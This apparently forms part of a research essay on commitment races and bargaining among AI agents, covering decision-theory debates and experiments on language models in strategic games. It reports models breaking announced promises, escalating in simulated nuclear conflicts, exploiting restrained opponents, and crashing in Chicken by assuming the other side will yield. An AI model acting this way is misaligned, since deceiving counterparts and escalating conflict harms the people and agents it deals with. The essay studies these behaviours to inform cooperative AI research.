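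DiGiovanni describes collective-action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents. Suppose two AIs run delivery drones over the same city. Both want to avoid collisions, and a shared traffic system would let them do so. But they may disagree about whose drones get the shortest routes. A better traffic system won't settle that disagreement, and one that lets each AI make its demands more credible might make it worse.

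This weakens the argument that superintelligent agents that can escape mutual defection can surely escape commitment races too. DiGiovanni notes that Yudkowsky's suspicion rests partly on the success with the Prisoner's Dilemma, though he doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of confusing the two kinds of problem. But Yudkowsky also offered a rule made for bargaining, and that rule needs a separate answer.

### Whether the Fair Policy changes what others demand

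DiGiovanni thinks the Fair Policy of refusing unfair demands just often enough would solve the whole problem if virtually every capable agent adopted it. That would require them to bargain in much the same way. Otherwise, the policy depends on the opponent to look at the responder's policy and choose the best demand in reply.

The responder doesn't adjust her policy to suit the opponent, because that would leave her open to exploitation. The opponent can reason the same way and refuse to adjust to her. It may expect that many agents will give in to a demand if nothing they do can change it, and so commit to demanding $6 without considering what this responder will do.

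Her refusals then cost both of them money without changing anything. Compared with giving in, she loses about 67 cents on average and the opponent loses about $1. The policy is still worthwhile if enough other opponents respond to it by demanding less. If they would all demand $6 from someone who always gives in, she gains when more than 40 percent of them would ask for only $5 once they knew her policy. If they would otherwise demand $9, just over 10 percent is enough. The Fair Policy is thus easier to justify against gross exploitation than against opponents whose idea of fairness is only slightly different. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which defined bullying differently, had the second sort of dispute.

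DiGiovanni notes that both sides can use the same argument. The responder expects an opponent who sees her commitment to ask for less, and the opponent expects a responder who sees its commitment to accept less. Each is right only if the other agent adapts.

Kokotajlo suggested a broader defence, in which an AI checks every option it considers for signs that someone is exploiting it and rejects any that look too suspicious. DiGiovanni replied that a would-be exploiter could adopt an equally rigid rule against compromise. Kokotajlo answered that exploiters have to gain something, so nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, though others might still hurt it. DiGiovanni agreed, but said that this made the claim almost trivially true, and being impossible to exploit doesn't keep an agent out of ruinous fights.

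Yudkowsky said that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet a committed opponent. DiGiovanni thinks this is unfair to the opponent, because an agent that carries out a threat for no benefit may be following through on a commitment that looked profitable when it was made.

One commenter proposed that an agent playing Chicken should first try to agree with its opponent on a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If that failed because the opponent had committed to driving straight, the agent should drive straight often enough to make the opponent regret the commitment. Soto asked why this should persuade the opponent to accept the agent's notion of fairness, since the opponent might instead punish anyone whose notion was too far from its own.

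Yudkowsky's approach is to refuse such a player often enough that it gains nothing by punishing people. An agent that considers this beforehand will see no point in becoming a punisher. But this doesn't help against an agent that has already committed to punishing in the hope of meeting opponents who give in. Soto's concern is that the two agents then fail to coordinate and both lose, even if the refusals deny the punisher a profit.

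DiGiovanni raises a different problem with Yudkowsky's method of conceding in steps, which is that one of the agents may not agree to use it. He accepts that once both have agreed, they avoid conflict and neither benefits from exaggerating its claim. He imagines Clippy, the AI that is sure its opponent will back down, facing Friendly, an AI that shares our values.

Suppose Clippy plans to demand 80 units out of 100 and sees a 90 percent chance that Friendly will give in. Clippy then expects 72 units on average, even if a fight would leave it with nothing. Under the stepwise method, Friendly could safely insist on its own idea of fairness, because disagreement would no longer lead to a fight. If Friendly thinks an equal split is fair, the method is designed to leave Clippy with less than 50 if it claims more than that. So Clippy declines to use the method. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't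 be so confident that Friendly will give in, but he says this needs a separate argument.

Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy doesn't. Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy hadn't taken part, perhaps after Friendly had learned many other things. This may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni favours changes to bargaining that leave everyone better off without requiring them to agree on what is fair, though he warns that agents may not adopt these changes.

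### What an agent lets its choices depend on

Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information. But the agent still has to decide in advance which facts will affect its actions, and Soto thinks this brings the problem back.

In Chicken, a driver who responds to the other's choice can be made to swerve, while one who ignores it may crash. According to Soto, no rule for making this trade-off suits every agent, because the best choice depends on what the agent expects others to do. Agents with different priors will therefore choose differently.

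Soto argues that others could still influence an agent that learned everything and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the agent made the decision without using those facts, it would be back to choosing from its prior.

An agent could avoid this problem if it knew exactly which situations to expect. For example, an agent that is going to bet on the trillionth digit of pi may prefer not to know the digit. If its only other use for the digit were to answer a question on a television quiz, it could plan to calculate the digit on the show and then forget it. In practice, agents seldom know which situations they will face or which facts will matter.

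Two updateless agents are therefore playing simultaneous Chicken again, and they crash if each starts out believing that the other will probably yield. Abram Demski, who has worked with Soto on this problem, describes it as "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness can help with simple oversights if the agent can work out what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen and others can verify that it reasons this way. Even then, the agent has an incentive to keep its choice independent of the other agent's demand.

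One commenter suggested a compromise in which agents respond to anything they work out by calculation but act as if they hadn't made observations, such as how a coin landed. These agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so races to commit early would end reasonably. They would do badly in some situations, including the bet on the digit of pi, but the commenter thought these would be rare.

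Soto replied that he would gladly follow this rule if he were sure that everyone else did. But other agents might prefer to exploit those who respond to what they work out, and might have committed to doing so before thinking for long. He doubts that all superintelligent agents would settle on the rule. Still, he thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation will be mostly safe in practice, because of the values and habits of thought that agents happen to have. So the trade-off may be impossible to remove in general but cause little trouble in the cases that arise.

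### A task that gets harder as the players improve

Many problems that look impossible to people will probably be easy for a superintelligent AI, and coordination might be one of them. Soto thinks this is a good rule of thumb for tasks whose difficulty is fixed. For example, beating a human at Go or turning the solar system into computers doesn't get harder as the AI gets smarter. Beating a copy of itself at Go does, because any improvement in the AI also improves its opponent.

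He believes avoiding waste in bargaining is more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but each can also find cleverer ways to get a little more for itself. An AI that knows far more game theory than we do will be bargaining with others that know just as much, and much of the value of its commitments will depend on how they think.

The comparison with Go is imperfect, because one player's win in Go is the other's loss, while two bargainers both want to avoid a fight. An exact copy may also be one of the easiest agents to cooperate with, as the program that checks for identical code shows. Soto allows that the ability to coordinate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, in which case sufficiently intelligent agents would coordinate easily. But he argues that this is an extra assumption, which isn't needed to predict that AI will get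 better at Go.

He puts the chance that most superintelligent agents can easily avoid waste and commitment races in their direct dealings with each other, without special preparation, at less than 50 percent. This is a rough personal judgement. He lists similar doubts about whether they would agree on how updateless to be or trade from behind a shared veil of ignorance, and considers easy coordination in direct dealings one of the likelier claims on the list. His estimate also allows for agents that coordinate only with difficulty, so he doesn't necessarily expect most of them to end up fighting.

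### Whether there is a general solution

When Wei Dai joined the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009. He wrote that he hadn't made much progress, and that everyone else working on the problem seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to extend that reasoning to other situations or build it into even an informal decision theory.

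Dai also thought it plausible that everyone simply tries to win the race by making the best commitments they can as quickly as they can, while limiting the damage, or that agents do a messy mixture of racing, trading and cooperating. In either case, there would be no correct theory that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and follow to avoid the problem. He wanted readers to understand that researchers don't already know the answer in principle, so the remaining work is more than getting AIs to follow it.

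Yudkowsky admitted in his reply to Dai that he had no first-principles solution to the structural problem. Their positions are therefore closer than their opening remarks suggest, though Yudkowsky expects a solution to be found and Dai isn't sure one exists.

Kokotajlo also took Dai's doubt seriously, but was less troubled by it. He thought there might be no simple algorithm that performs well among many different agents who can learn about each other and rewrite themselves, and that perhaps most people would do better in such a world than the best simple algorithm. He concluded that researchers should also study messier kinds of decision-making, such as that of a wise and virtuous person with good tools and plenty of time to think. On this view, the lack of an elegant theory is weak evidence about how real AIs will behave, since people have managed without one.

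DiGiovanni is also fairly optimistic. He thinks an agent would probably want to make the most dangerous commitments only if its values were extreme by human standards and it had little to lose from a fight. But he objects to arguments that treat the problem as already solved.

One reader asked DiGiovanni why people should work on these problems when future AIs will understand them better and have strong reasons to solve them. He agreed that some of the work can wait, but he thought commitment races were subtle enough that an early AI might handle them badly if it had never reflected on them. An AI can be excellent at tasks it does alone, and at cooperating with agents who want the same outcome, but still be bad at bargaining. He also feared that people might build a bad bargaining policy into early AIs before those AIs could correct it, for example by training them to follow the Fair Policy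 with nothing to limit the damage if their opponents didn't.

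## Whether capable agents would come to bargain in the same way

If nearly all capable agents followed the Fair Policy and agreed on what was fair, they would have little reason to race to make commitments. Yudkowsky expects something like this of superintelligent agents, and DiGiovanni doubts it. On many problems, better reasoners end up with the same methods because those methods work, just as two engineers working separately will calculate the load on a bridge in much the same way. It is less clear whether AIs that have never met would arrive at the same division of a disputed resource.

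### How much similarity is enough

An agent that must commit before it can talk to anyone may be tempted to demand more than half. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that to hold back, the agent would need to believe that other agents reason so similarly that if it makes a greedy demand, they probably will too. So the agents must resemble each other, and each must treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

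*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines stability in a way that lets us calculate how much resemblance is needed. Suppose everyone follows the same strategy and one agent considers switching to another. Let *b* be the probability the agent assigns to its opponent making the same switch. If *b* is 0, the agents choose independently, as ordinary game theory assumes, and if *b* is 1, they are in effect exact copies. A strategy is stable if an agent that takes *b* into account expects no gain from switching.

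In the earlier game of Chicken, two drivers who both waited got 3 each, a lone committed driver got 5, and a crash cost each of them 20. If both drivers plan to wait, switching to a commitment is worth

5(1 − *b*) − 20*b*,

which is less than 3 once *b* is above 8 percent. So even a modest suspicion that they think alike would hold both drivers back. If a crash costs only 2, *b* has to be above about 29 percent. Convergence therefore doesn't need to be anywhere near complete to prevent the most ruinous fights.

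This supports Yudkowsky's side, but it depends on the game being symmetrical. Both drivers have the same options, so "the same switch" has an obvious meaning. That isn't true in Kokotajlo's story of the two AIs with different definitions of bullying. When one party can use only half of the resource, "ask for what I would ask for in your place" might mean the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each AI could be right that the other reasons about commitments as it does, and still be wrong about how much the other will ask for.

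An agent may also prefer not to resemble its opponent. DiGiovanni points out that an AI confident that its counterpart will concede has an incentive to make its own bargaining decisions less dependent on the kind of reasoning the counterpart uses, if it can.

### One decision theory, several procedures

Two AIs could share a decision theory and still bargain differently. DiGiovanni suggests they might differ, for example, in how they model the problem, which evidence about other agents they notice, and how they approximate calculations too long to do in full. Suppose two AIs that both maximize expected value are negotiating over radio frequencies. One treats the negotiation as a single encounter and studies its opponent's past contracts, while the other treats it as the first of many and studies how its opponent was built. They may make quite different demands even though both follow the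 same theory.

A bargaining method is effective only against particular opponents, unlike a method of calculating loads, which works for any bridge. DiGiovanni therefore argues that experience could teach highly capable agents different bargaining methods, if they met different opponents in their earlier, less important dealings or began with different expectations about whom they would meet.

Suppose one AI has worked in a market where 70 percent of its partners give way to a demand for 80 units out of 100, and the rest walk away. Demanding 80 earns it 56 units on average, which is better than the 50 it could safely ask for. Another AI has worked in a market where only half of its partners give way, so demanding 80 would earn it 40 on average, and it has learned to ask for 50. Each has found the best method for the partners it knows. When the two meet over something far more valuable and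 bargain as they have learned to, their demands add up to 130 percent of it. Greater intelligence would have helped each AI learn its own market faster, but they would still have learned different demands because their markets differed.

Custom might lead agents to bargain in the same way even without a shared theory, just as drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road because everyone else does. Once nearly everyone in a market insists on half, an AI that asks for more will mostly lose deals. One of DiGiovanni's readers suggested that AIs might moderate their demands after seeing that most agents accept only a roughly fair split. This seems plausible for AIs that develop in one economy, but AIs from separate economies might have different customs.

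Early AI systems may also resemble each other simply because they have a common origin. Kundu and colleagues note that interacting agents often run on the same family of models, and that researchers have found striking similarities between different companies' models, including in the errors they make. This may be a better reason to expect early convergence than any argument about superintelligence. But such similarity offers no protection against an AI with a different origin, and users can give copies of one model conflicting instructions.

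### Would an agent choose its own decision theory?

Self-modifying agents might come to bargain in the same way if flawed decision theories led their followers to abandon them. An agent endorses its own theory if, given the power to adopt any decision theory, it would keep the one it has. The philosophers Brian Skyrms (1982) and Christopher Meacham (2010) discussed a closely related property called self-recommendation. Meacham also considered theories that lead to disaster only when an agent can't bind itself in advance, and suggested that this should count against them.

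Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests whether a decision theory recommends itself by using it to choose one decision theory for a problem the chooser hasn't seen yet. The theory is self-undermining if it isn't among the choices it permits. Pettigrew argues that such a theory can't be correct, because a correct theory would never make its own use irrational.

Pettigrew prefers this test to arguments that show a theory failing in one carefully chosen case. For example, a theory called Maximin recommends the option with the best worst case. Suppose someone who follows it is offered 1 for certain or 3 only if it rains, and then 1 for certain or 3 only if it stays dry. They take the certain 1 both times and end up with 2, although the two gambles together would have guaranteed 3. Pettigrew replies that a theory that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Deciding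 how to weigh those situations requires a decision theory, so he evaluates each theory's overall performance by that theory's own standards.

Standard expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test. A well-known rival that gives extra weight to risk fails it, as do nearly all the theories he examines for agents without precise probabilities. So reflection might rule out quite a few theories. But a theory can pass without being right, since one that permits every option also recommends itself. And two agents that both maximize expected utility may have different priors and goals, and so calculate different demands.

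Pettigrew also uses a version of expected utility theory in which an agent's options are independent of the state of the world. This leaves out the problems on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. The classic example is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one, and a reliable predictor has put the million in only if it expected you to take just the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines a Newcomb-like problem as one in which an act gives evidence about the world beyond anything it causes. A commitment race between two AIs that think alike could be such a problem.

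A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. But if it could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would make itself take only one, much as the agent in the earlier example rewrote itself to cooperate with its future copy. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that causal decision theory therefore fails to endorse itself.

As in the earlier blackmail example, an agent that rewrites itself this way ignores predictions based on what it was like before the rewrite. Suppose one predictor scans an AI on Monday and fills its boxes, the AI rewrites itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor scans it on Wednesday. If the AI follows causal decision theory on Tuesday, it will make itself take one box from the second predictor but both from the first. If both predictors are accurate, it ends up with $1,001,000. If it had rewritten itself on Sunday, it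 would have got $2 million.

The new version would not correct this, because it still treats Monday's prediction as fixed. An AI that followed evidential decision theory on Tuesday would have treated its choice of rewrite as evidence about Monday's prediction, and would have made itself take one box from both predictors. The two AIs have the same powers and goal but settle on different rules, and neither sees a reason to adopt the other's.

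Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls the causal agent's successor "son of CDT". It says this successor and updateless decision theory are both stable under reflection, in different ways. An advanced AI would repair its poor vision if that got in the way of its goals, but it would have no such reason to repair a decision theory that people would consider bad. According to Arbital, priors persist in a similar way, because an agent with a given prior wants its copies to have the same prior or an updated version of it.

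The Center on Long-Term Risk cites work by Emery Cooper and colleagues for the conclusion that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting". Safe Pareto improvements are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. The center asks whether future AIs' willingness to adopt them might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and of people, even if nobody deliberately locked those attitudes in.

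Two AIs trained on much the same text are similar because of something that happened before either rewrote itself. A causal agent's successor, which recognizes only connections formed after the rewrite, will ignore that similarity and set *b* at 0 in the Chicken calculation, however alike the two AIs are. The AIs can still cooperate by making their commitments conditional if they can read each other's code before committing, but in a commitment race they may not get the chance to read it.

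### Would bad bargainers lose out?

Agents might also come to bargain in the same way because those that bargained badly lost their resources, or because developers stopped using them. People who favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem often argue that agents who one-box end up richer. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to one-boxing, but he reluctantly concluded that this argument doesn't show that one-boxing agents will take over.

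A causal decision theorist can commit in advance to taking one box and collect the same million. The theories lead to different choices when the agent had no earlier chance to commit. If the stranger from the counterfactual mugging turns up unannounced and asks for his $100, an updateless agent pays and a causal one keeps the money. DiGiovanni argues that selection favours agents whose observable character leads others to treat them well. It doesn't obviously favour an agent for acting in ways that would have helped if someone had been watching.

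One reader replied that if causal agents keep rewriting themselves to act like followers of another decision theory, one could fairly say their own theory is losing. DiGiovanni answered that they have no reason to copy the other theory in situations where the rewrite can't influence anyone. His example is an agent that would rather make a hawkish demand but commits to a fair one, even though its opponents won't see that commitment before making their own. He doubts that selection favours this behaviour strongly enough to solve the problem.

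Selection might still weed out reckless agents by ruining them. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly showed that a gambler who reinvests his winnings can go broke on bets that are profitable on average. Suppose an AI repeatedly risks everything on a hard bargaining gambit that multiplies its resources by 1.5 nine times in ten and destroys 99 percent of them the other time. On average, its resources grow by

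0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 − 1 = 0.351,

or about 35 percent a round. But over ten typical rounds it wins nine times and loses once, which leaves it with 1.5⁹ × 0.01, or about 38 percent of what it started with. Its typical holdings shrink by about 9 percent a round.

An agent that always yields may do no better. Suppose another AI never fights, but hands over a tenth of its resources each round to whoever threatens it. The table compares both AIs with a third, which tries the same gambit as the first but risks only 71 percent of its resources each time, roughly the share Kelly's method recommends. Each starts with 100 units.

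| | Average change per round | Typical change per round | Typical holdings after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Risks everything** | +35% | −9% | 0.8 |
| **Risks 71 percent** | +25% | +16% | 200,000 |
| **Always yields** | −10% | −10% | 0.5 |

With these invented numbers, selection works against both the reckless AI and the timid one. It favours AIs that still try the gambit but limit how much they risk. An AI that commits itself to fight to the end over everything it has can't limit its risk this way.

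Whether the reckless die out also depends on how one counts. After 50 rounds, about one in 200 of the AIs that risk everything will never have lost, and those few will hold about 96 percent of the whole group's resources. If the future belongs to whoever controls the most, a lucky gambler may matter more than all the ruined ones. (In practice nobody could keep multiplying their resources for that long.)

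The gambit would also work less often as the agents that yield disappear, and it benefits a typical user only if it works more than about 92 percent of the time. But when few agents are aggressive, aggression becomes advantageous again. In the earlier Chicken game, committing is advantageous only if fewer than about 9 percent of opponents commit, so the population would settle near that figure as successful strategies spread. Selection can therefore keep two ways of bargaining in the population indefinitely.

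### What training rewards

For AI systems, much of the selection happens in training. Bell and colleagues studied an early version of the question in 2021, using reinforcement learning agents that estimate the value of each action from experience, usually take the one that looks best, and occasionally try another. Suppose such an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem against a predictor that knows its habits but can't foresee its experiments. While the agent mostly takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts $1 million in it, so whenever the agent experiments with taking both boxes it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1 million. It learns to take both, and the predictor stops putting in the million. Taking both then earns $1,000 and taking only the opaque box earns nothing, so the agent keeps taking both and earns far less than it did at the start.

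Bell and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that others already expect that policy. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take both boxes. In some environments, the agent may never settle on a policy. The proof doesn't directly cover today's language models, because developers usually train them by making whole responses more or less likely, without estimating the value of each action.

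A more recent experiment found a similar effect in the language model Kimi K2.6. Researchers trained it on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each response by how its choice would have fared against the other responses in its group, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. A response that defects can never score below that average, so training favoured defection. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model so crudely, but the experiment shows that training can change a model's general views about decision theory as well as its choices in a game.

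### Whether models' views are converging

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset of questions to measure language models' capabilities and attitudes on Newcomb-like problems. The capability questions have answers on which experts agree, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The attitude questions, which now number 130, ask what the model itself would do or which argument it accepts. Among the models they first tested, more capable ones tended to favour evidential decision theory more. To check whether stronger models were merely better at applying a preference that all the models shared, they controlled for how well each model understood the particular case, and general capability still predicted its attitude.

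The trend has continued in later models. Anthropic found the same correlation when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted by Kundu and colleagues, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation. Across all the models that the dataset's makers have compared, the correlation between capability and disfavouring causal decision theory is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, 100 times out of 100.

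Such strong agreement between two companies' models is evidence for Yudkowsky's side, but nobody knows what causes it. The models may agree because the argument is better. They may also have been trained on the same internet forums, where these theories are popular, or on one another's outputs. Fable 5 takes both boxes under one standard wording of Newcomb's problem but only one when told to disregard what most philosophers think, so some of its answers seem to reflect deference to them. If the agreement comes from shared training data, it tells us little about an AI trained on different data.

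The scores also need careful interpretation. Cooper, who helped create the dataset, reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with evidential decision theory. After she set aside questions that also measure something else, 17 remained. On 13 of these, she thought that evidential, updateless and functional decision theory all gave the same answer, so the model was departing from all three. One of the questions she set aside asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that leans towards causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as a "causal" answer, though one could say no without favouring the theory.

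Two AIs that agreed completely about Newcomb's problem would still have to agree on a number to strike a bargain. Sharing attitudes also doesn't guarantee that they would act alike, since Kundu and colleagues found that nine models reacted very differently to being told how similar their opponent was.

A better test would use capable AIs from different developers, with different bargaining histories, and give them lopsided problems like the one on which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions disagree. Each AI would have to bind itself before seeing the other's demand. Yudkowsky's expectation would look right if clashes between AIs of separate origin became rare as capability rose, while DiGiovanni's doubts would look right if only AIs with a common origin learned to avoid clashes. The researchers should then let the AIs revise their own decision procedures and repeat the test, because AIs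 that agree beforehand might not agree afterwards.

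## Whether present AI systems behave like narrow consequentialists

Kokotajlo's argument that simple outcome-maximizers get trapped early assumes AI systems that threaten or yield depending on which gets them a better outcome. But he expects few systems to start out that way, and he expects those that do to change once they understand commitment races.

Bullying wastes resources when the targets resist, is likely to start nasty fights with them, and may even lead them to gang up on the bully in advance. So each agent that acquires a defence against exploitation also helps protect agents without one, as long as bullies can't tell them apart.

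People have long lived with something like commitment races, so agents needn't work out these defences from theory. Kokotajlo mentions cultures in which anyone could swear an oath and would lose a lot of status by breaking it, and ideas of fairness that let people with different interests deal with each other without rewarding exploiters. The historical record shows how well these ideas worked, including when people from different cultures met. A system that learns from this record might pick up the habits without knowing why they are useful.

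Wei Dai doubted that AIs would handle threats better than the people they learn from. He counted religious threats of hell among the bluffs people give in to, and pointed out that popular films are full of heroes who surrender to threats. Most philosophers also seem inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dai suggested that AIs might do better by learning from people with better intuitions, such as alignment researchers.

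He also worried about threats unlike any in human experience. Today an exploiter who wants people's labour has to keep them alive and not too unhappy, and watch for rebellion. A future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo shares this worry and expects people to become worse at handling threats.

Language models learn from human writing, so they offer some evidence on whether human habits carry over to AI systems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with published results on people. In the Ultimatum Game, only one model matched the average human offer of about 40 percent. In studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or didn't cooperate at all.

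People who pay into a shared fund usually pay less over successive rounds, and only one model reproduced this. A simple simulated player, which cooperates only if others do, cut its contributions from 48 to 7 percent of its money, much as people do. The human decline is partly a defence against free riders, so its absence in the other models is a slight sign that they haven't inherited that defence. But a group of models that all paid in generously would have had no free riders to defend against.

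### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

In an older experiment, described in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained much simpler learning agents separately and then paired them. In one game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, while if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

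Three impartial rules lead to different outcomes. Maximizing the total leads to Bach, favouring whoever is worse off leads to Stravinsky, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, some agents punished opponents who were trying to be fair by a different standard because they mistook this for cheating, a misunderstanding much like the one that led Kokotajlo's two AIs to war.

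Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards and let them switch when they noticed an opponent using a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no standard in common. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one adopted the rigid agent's standard, which gives every developer a reason to make its own agent less flexible.

The researchers chose the standards by hand, the agents knew each other's payoffs, and none of them could decide when to commit. Still, these agents clashed without being narrow consequentialists. That supports DiGiovanni's doubts about convergence more than it supports the early trap.

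### Programs and promises

Experiments with language models provide little evidence about whether the models would bind themselves early, because the models have had only weak ways to do so.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each program could read its opponent's code. After each ten-round match, the model wrote a new program based on the results and the opponent's program, and this continued for ten matches. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

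The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones were only moderately exploited. Only about 10 percent of the programs written after the first match showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. This is very different from a commitment race, in which agents try not to react to each other. But reacting had little downside here, because each program bound the model for only one match.

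The researchers also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin game, plain payoff maximizers drove out both the honest and the deceptive agents. So whether exploitation wins out depends on the game. Neither game involves deciding who should get the larger share, which is what makes bargaining hard.

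*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines unenforced promises between AI agents. Agents in groups of five wrote private plans, took turns announcing what they would do, and then acted. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick were tested in six games, each lasting ten rounds.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its word 97 percent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where each diner is tempted to order the expensive meal, but only 15 percent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in the effort game, but it did 62 percent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

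Breaking a promise sometimes helped the whole group. For example, the Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but nearly always ordered cheap ones.

Some of the models improved quickly with experience. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, before it had seen any results, and only 6 percent of the time in the second. This is encouraging, but an agent that had made an irreversible commitment in the first round could not have benefited from what it learned.

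When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. An AI might therefore make a commitment it considers firm, only for its opponent to ignore it. In Chicken, that would be like throwing out the steering wheel when the other driver believes you can still steer.

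### Threats and those who give in

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. They chose at the same time, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played one of the 21 games against a copy of itself.

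No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, which could be as mild as an alert, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The rate fell to 18 percent once a side used tactical nuclear weapons.

The models refused to concede, so they seem unlike the cowards in Kokotajlo's account, who give in to any credible threat, but this result doesn't tell us how they would act if yielding were clearly the better option. Under the rules of the simulation, territory moved towards whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded would mostly have lost faster. A narrow consequentialist that cared only about winning might therefore have refused to concede too.

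There is more evidence of bullying. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to say it would show restraint and then do so. It lost all four of these games against other models. According to Payne, its opponents escalated because they expected it not to respond aggressively.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 broke its promises 10 percent of the time in the first round and more than 30 percent of the time a few rounds later. They suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to agents that had shown they were willing to do it. Fewer than one in twenty of these broken promises appeared in its private plans beforehand, so the model seems to have been reacting to an opportunity rather than following a plan.

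The clearest example comes from Chicken. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario had the structure of a simple game, and 379 were versions of Chicken. For six of the models, the researchers added text describing a message between the players or a contract, hoping this would help the players cooperate.

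In Chicken it had the opposite effect. When models read that the other side would swerve, they often went straight. Both sides could reason this way, so crashes rose from 6 percent of cases to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts, which existed only in the prompt and were not enforced. These crashes look more like oversights than deliberate gambles, since the models could have seen the danger by thinking a little more about the other side.

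However, exploiting an opponent who will yield doesn't prove that an agent is a narrow consequentialist. Yudkowsky would also hold out for $9 against an opponent that always adapts. Swerving for an opponent that has deliberately made itself unable to swerve would distinguish a narrow consequentialist, but the figures for messages and contracts don't cover that case.

Developers may be able to change how a model responds to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which a model must give in to a threat or refuse. A rival might threaten, for example, to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The researchers wanted models to treat a threat to burn money the same way as a threat to do harm.

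Further training on examples made the model's two responses to threats match much more closely than a simple instruction did, and so did a procedure that split the decision into three separate prompts. The researchers scored how closely the responses matched, not whether giving in was wise, and they did the further training on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. But if developers can shape a model's response to threats on purpose, they can probably also do it by accident.

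### Refusing unfair offers

There is much less evidence about whether language models refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game than about whether people do. The study of twelve models described above reports how much they offered, but a model that offers a fair share may still accept an unfair one.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, a 2026 paper, describes a bargaining program that never offers a person less than 37 percent of the pot but will offer another AI agent as little as 26 percent. If it doesn't know which it is dealing with, the minimum is 32 percent. The paper justifies these minimums by pointing out that people reject lopsided splits at a cost to themselves.

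The lower figure for AI agents suggests that the designers expected them to settle for less. The figure is a setting in a program, so we can't infer from it how often AI agents refuse offers. But a reputation for giving in could cost an AI agent money, because its opening offer when bargaining over $100 could be $11 lower than a person's would be.

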